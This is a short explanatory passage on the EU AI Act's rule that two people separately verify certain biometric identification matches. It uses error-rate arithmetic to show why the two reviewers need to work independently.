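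Adding a second reviewer can create another gap if each reviewer relies on the other. The AI Act requires at least two people to "separately" verify a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and work independently, both will miss only 1%, but they will still miss 10% if the second trusts the first. An organisation can make independent checks more likely by hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second.
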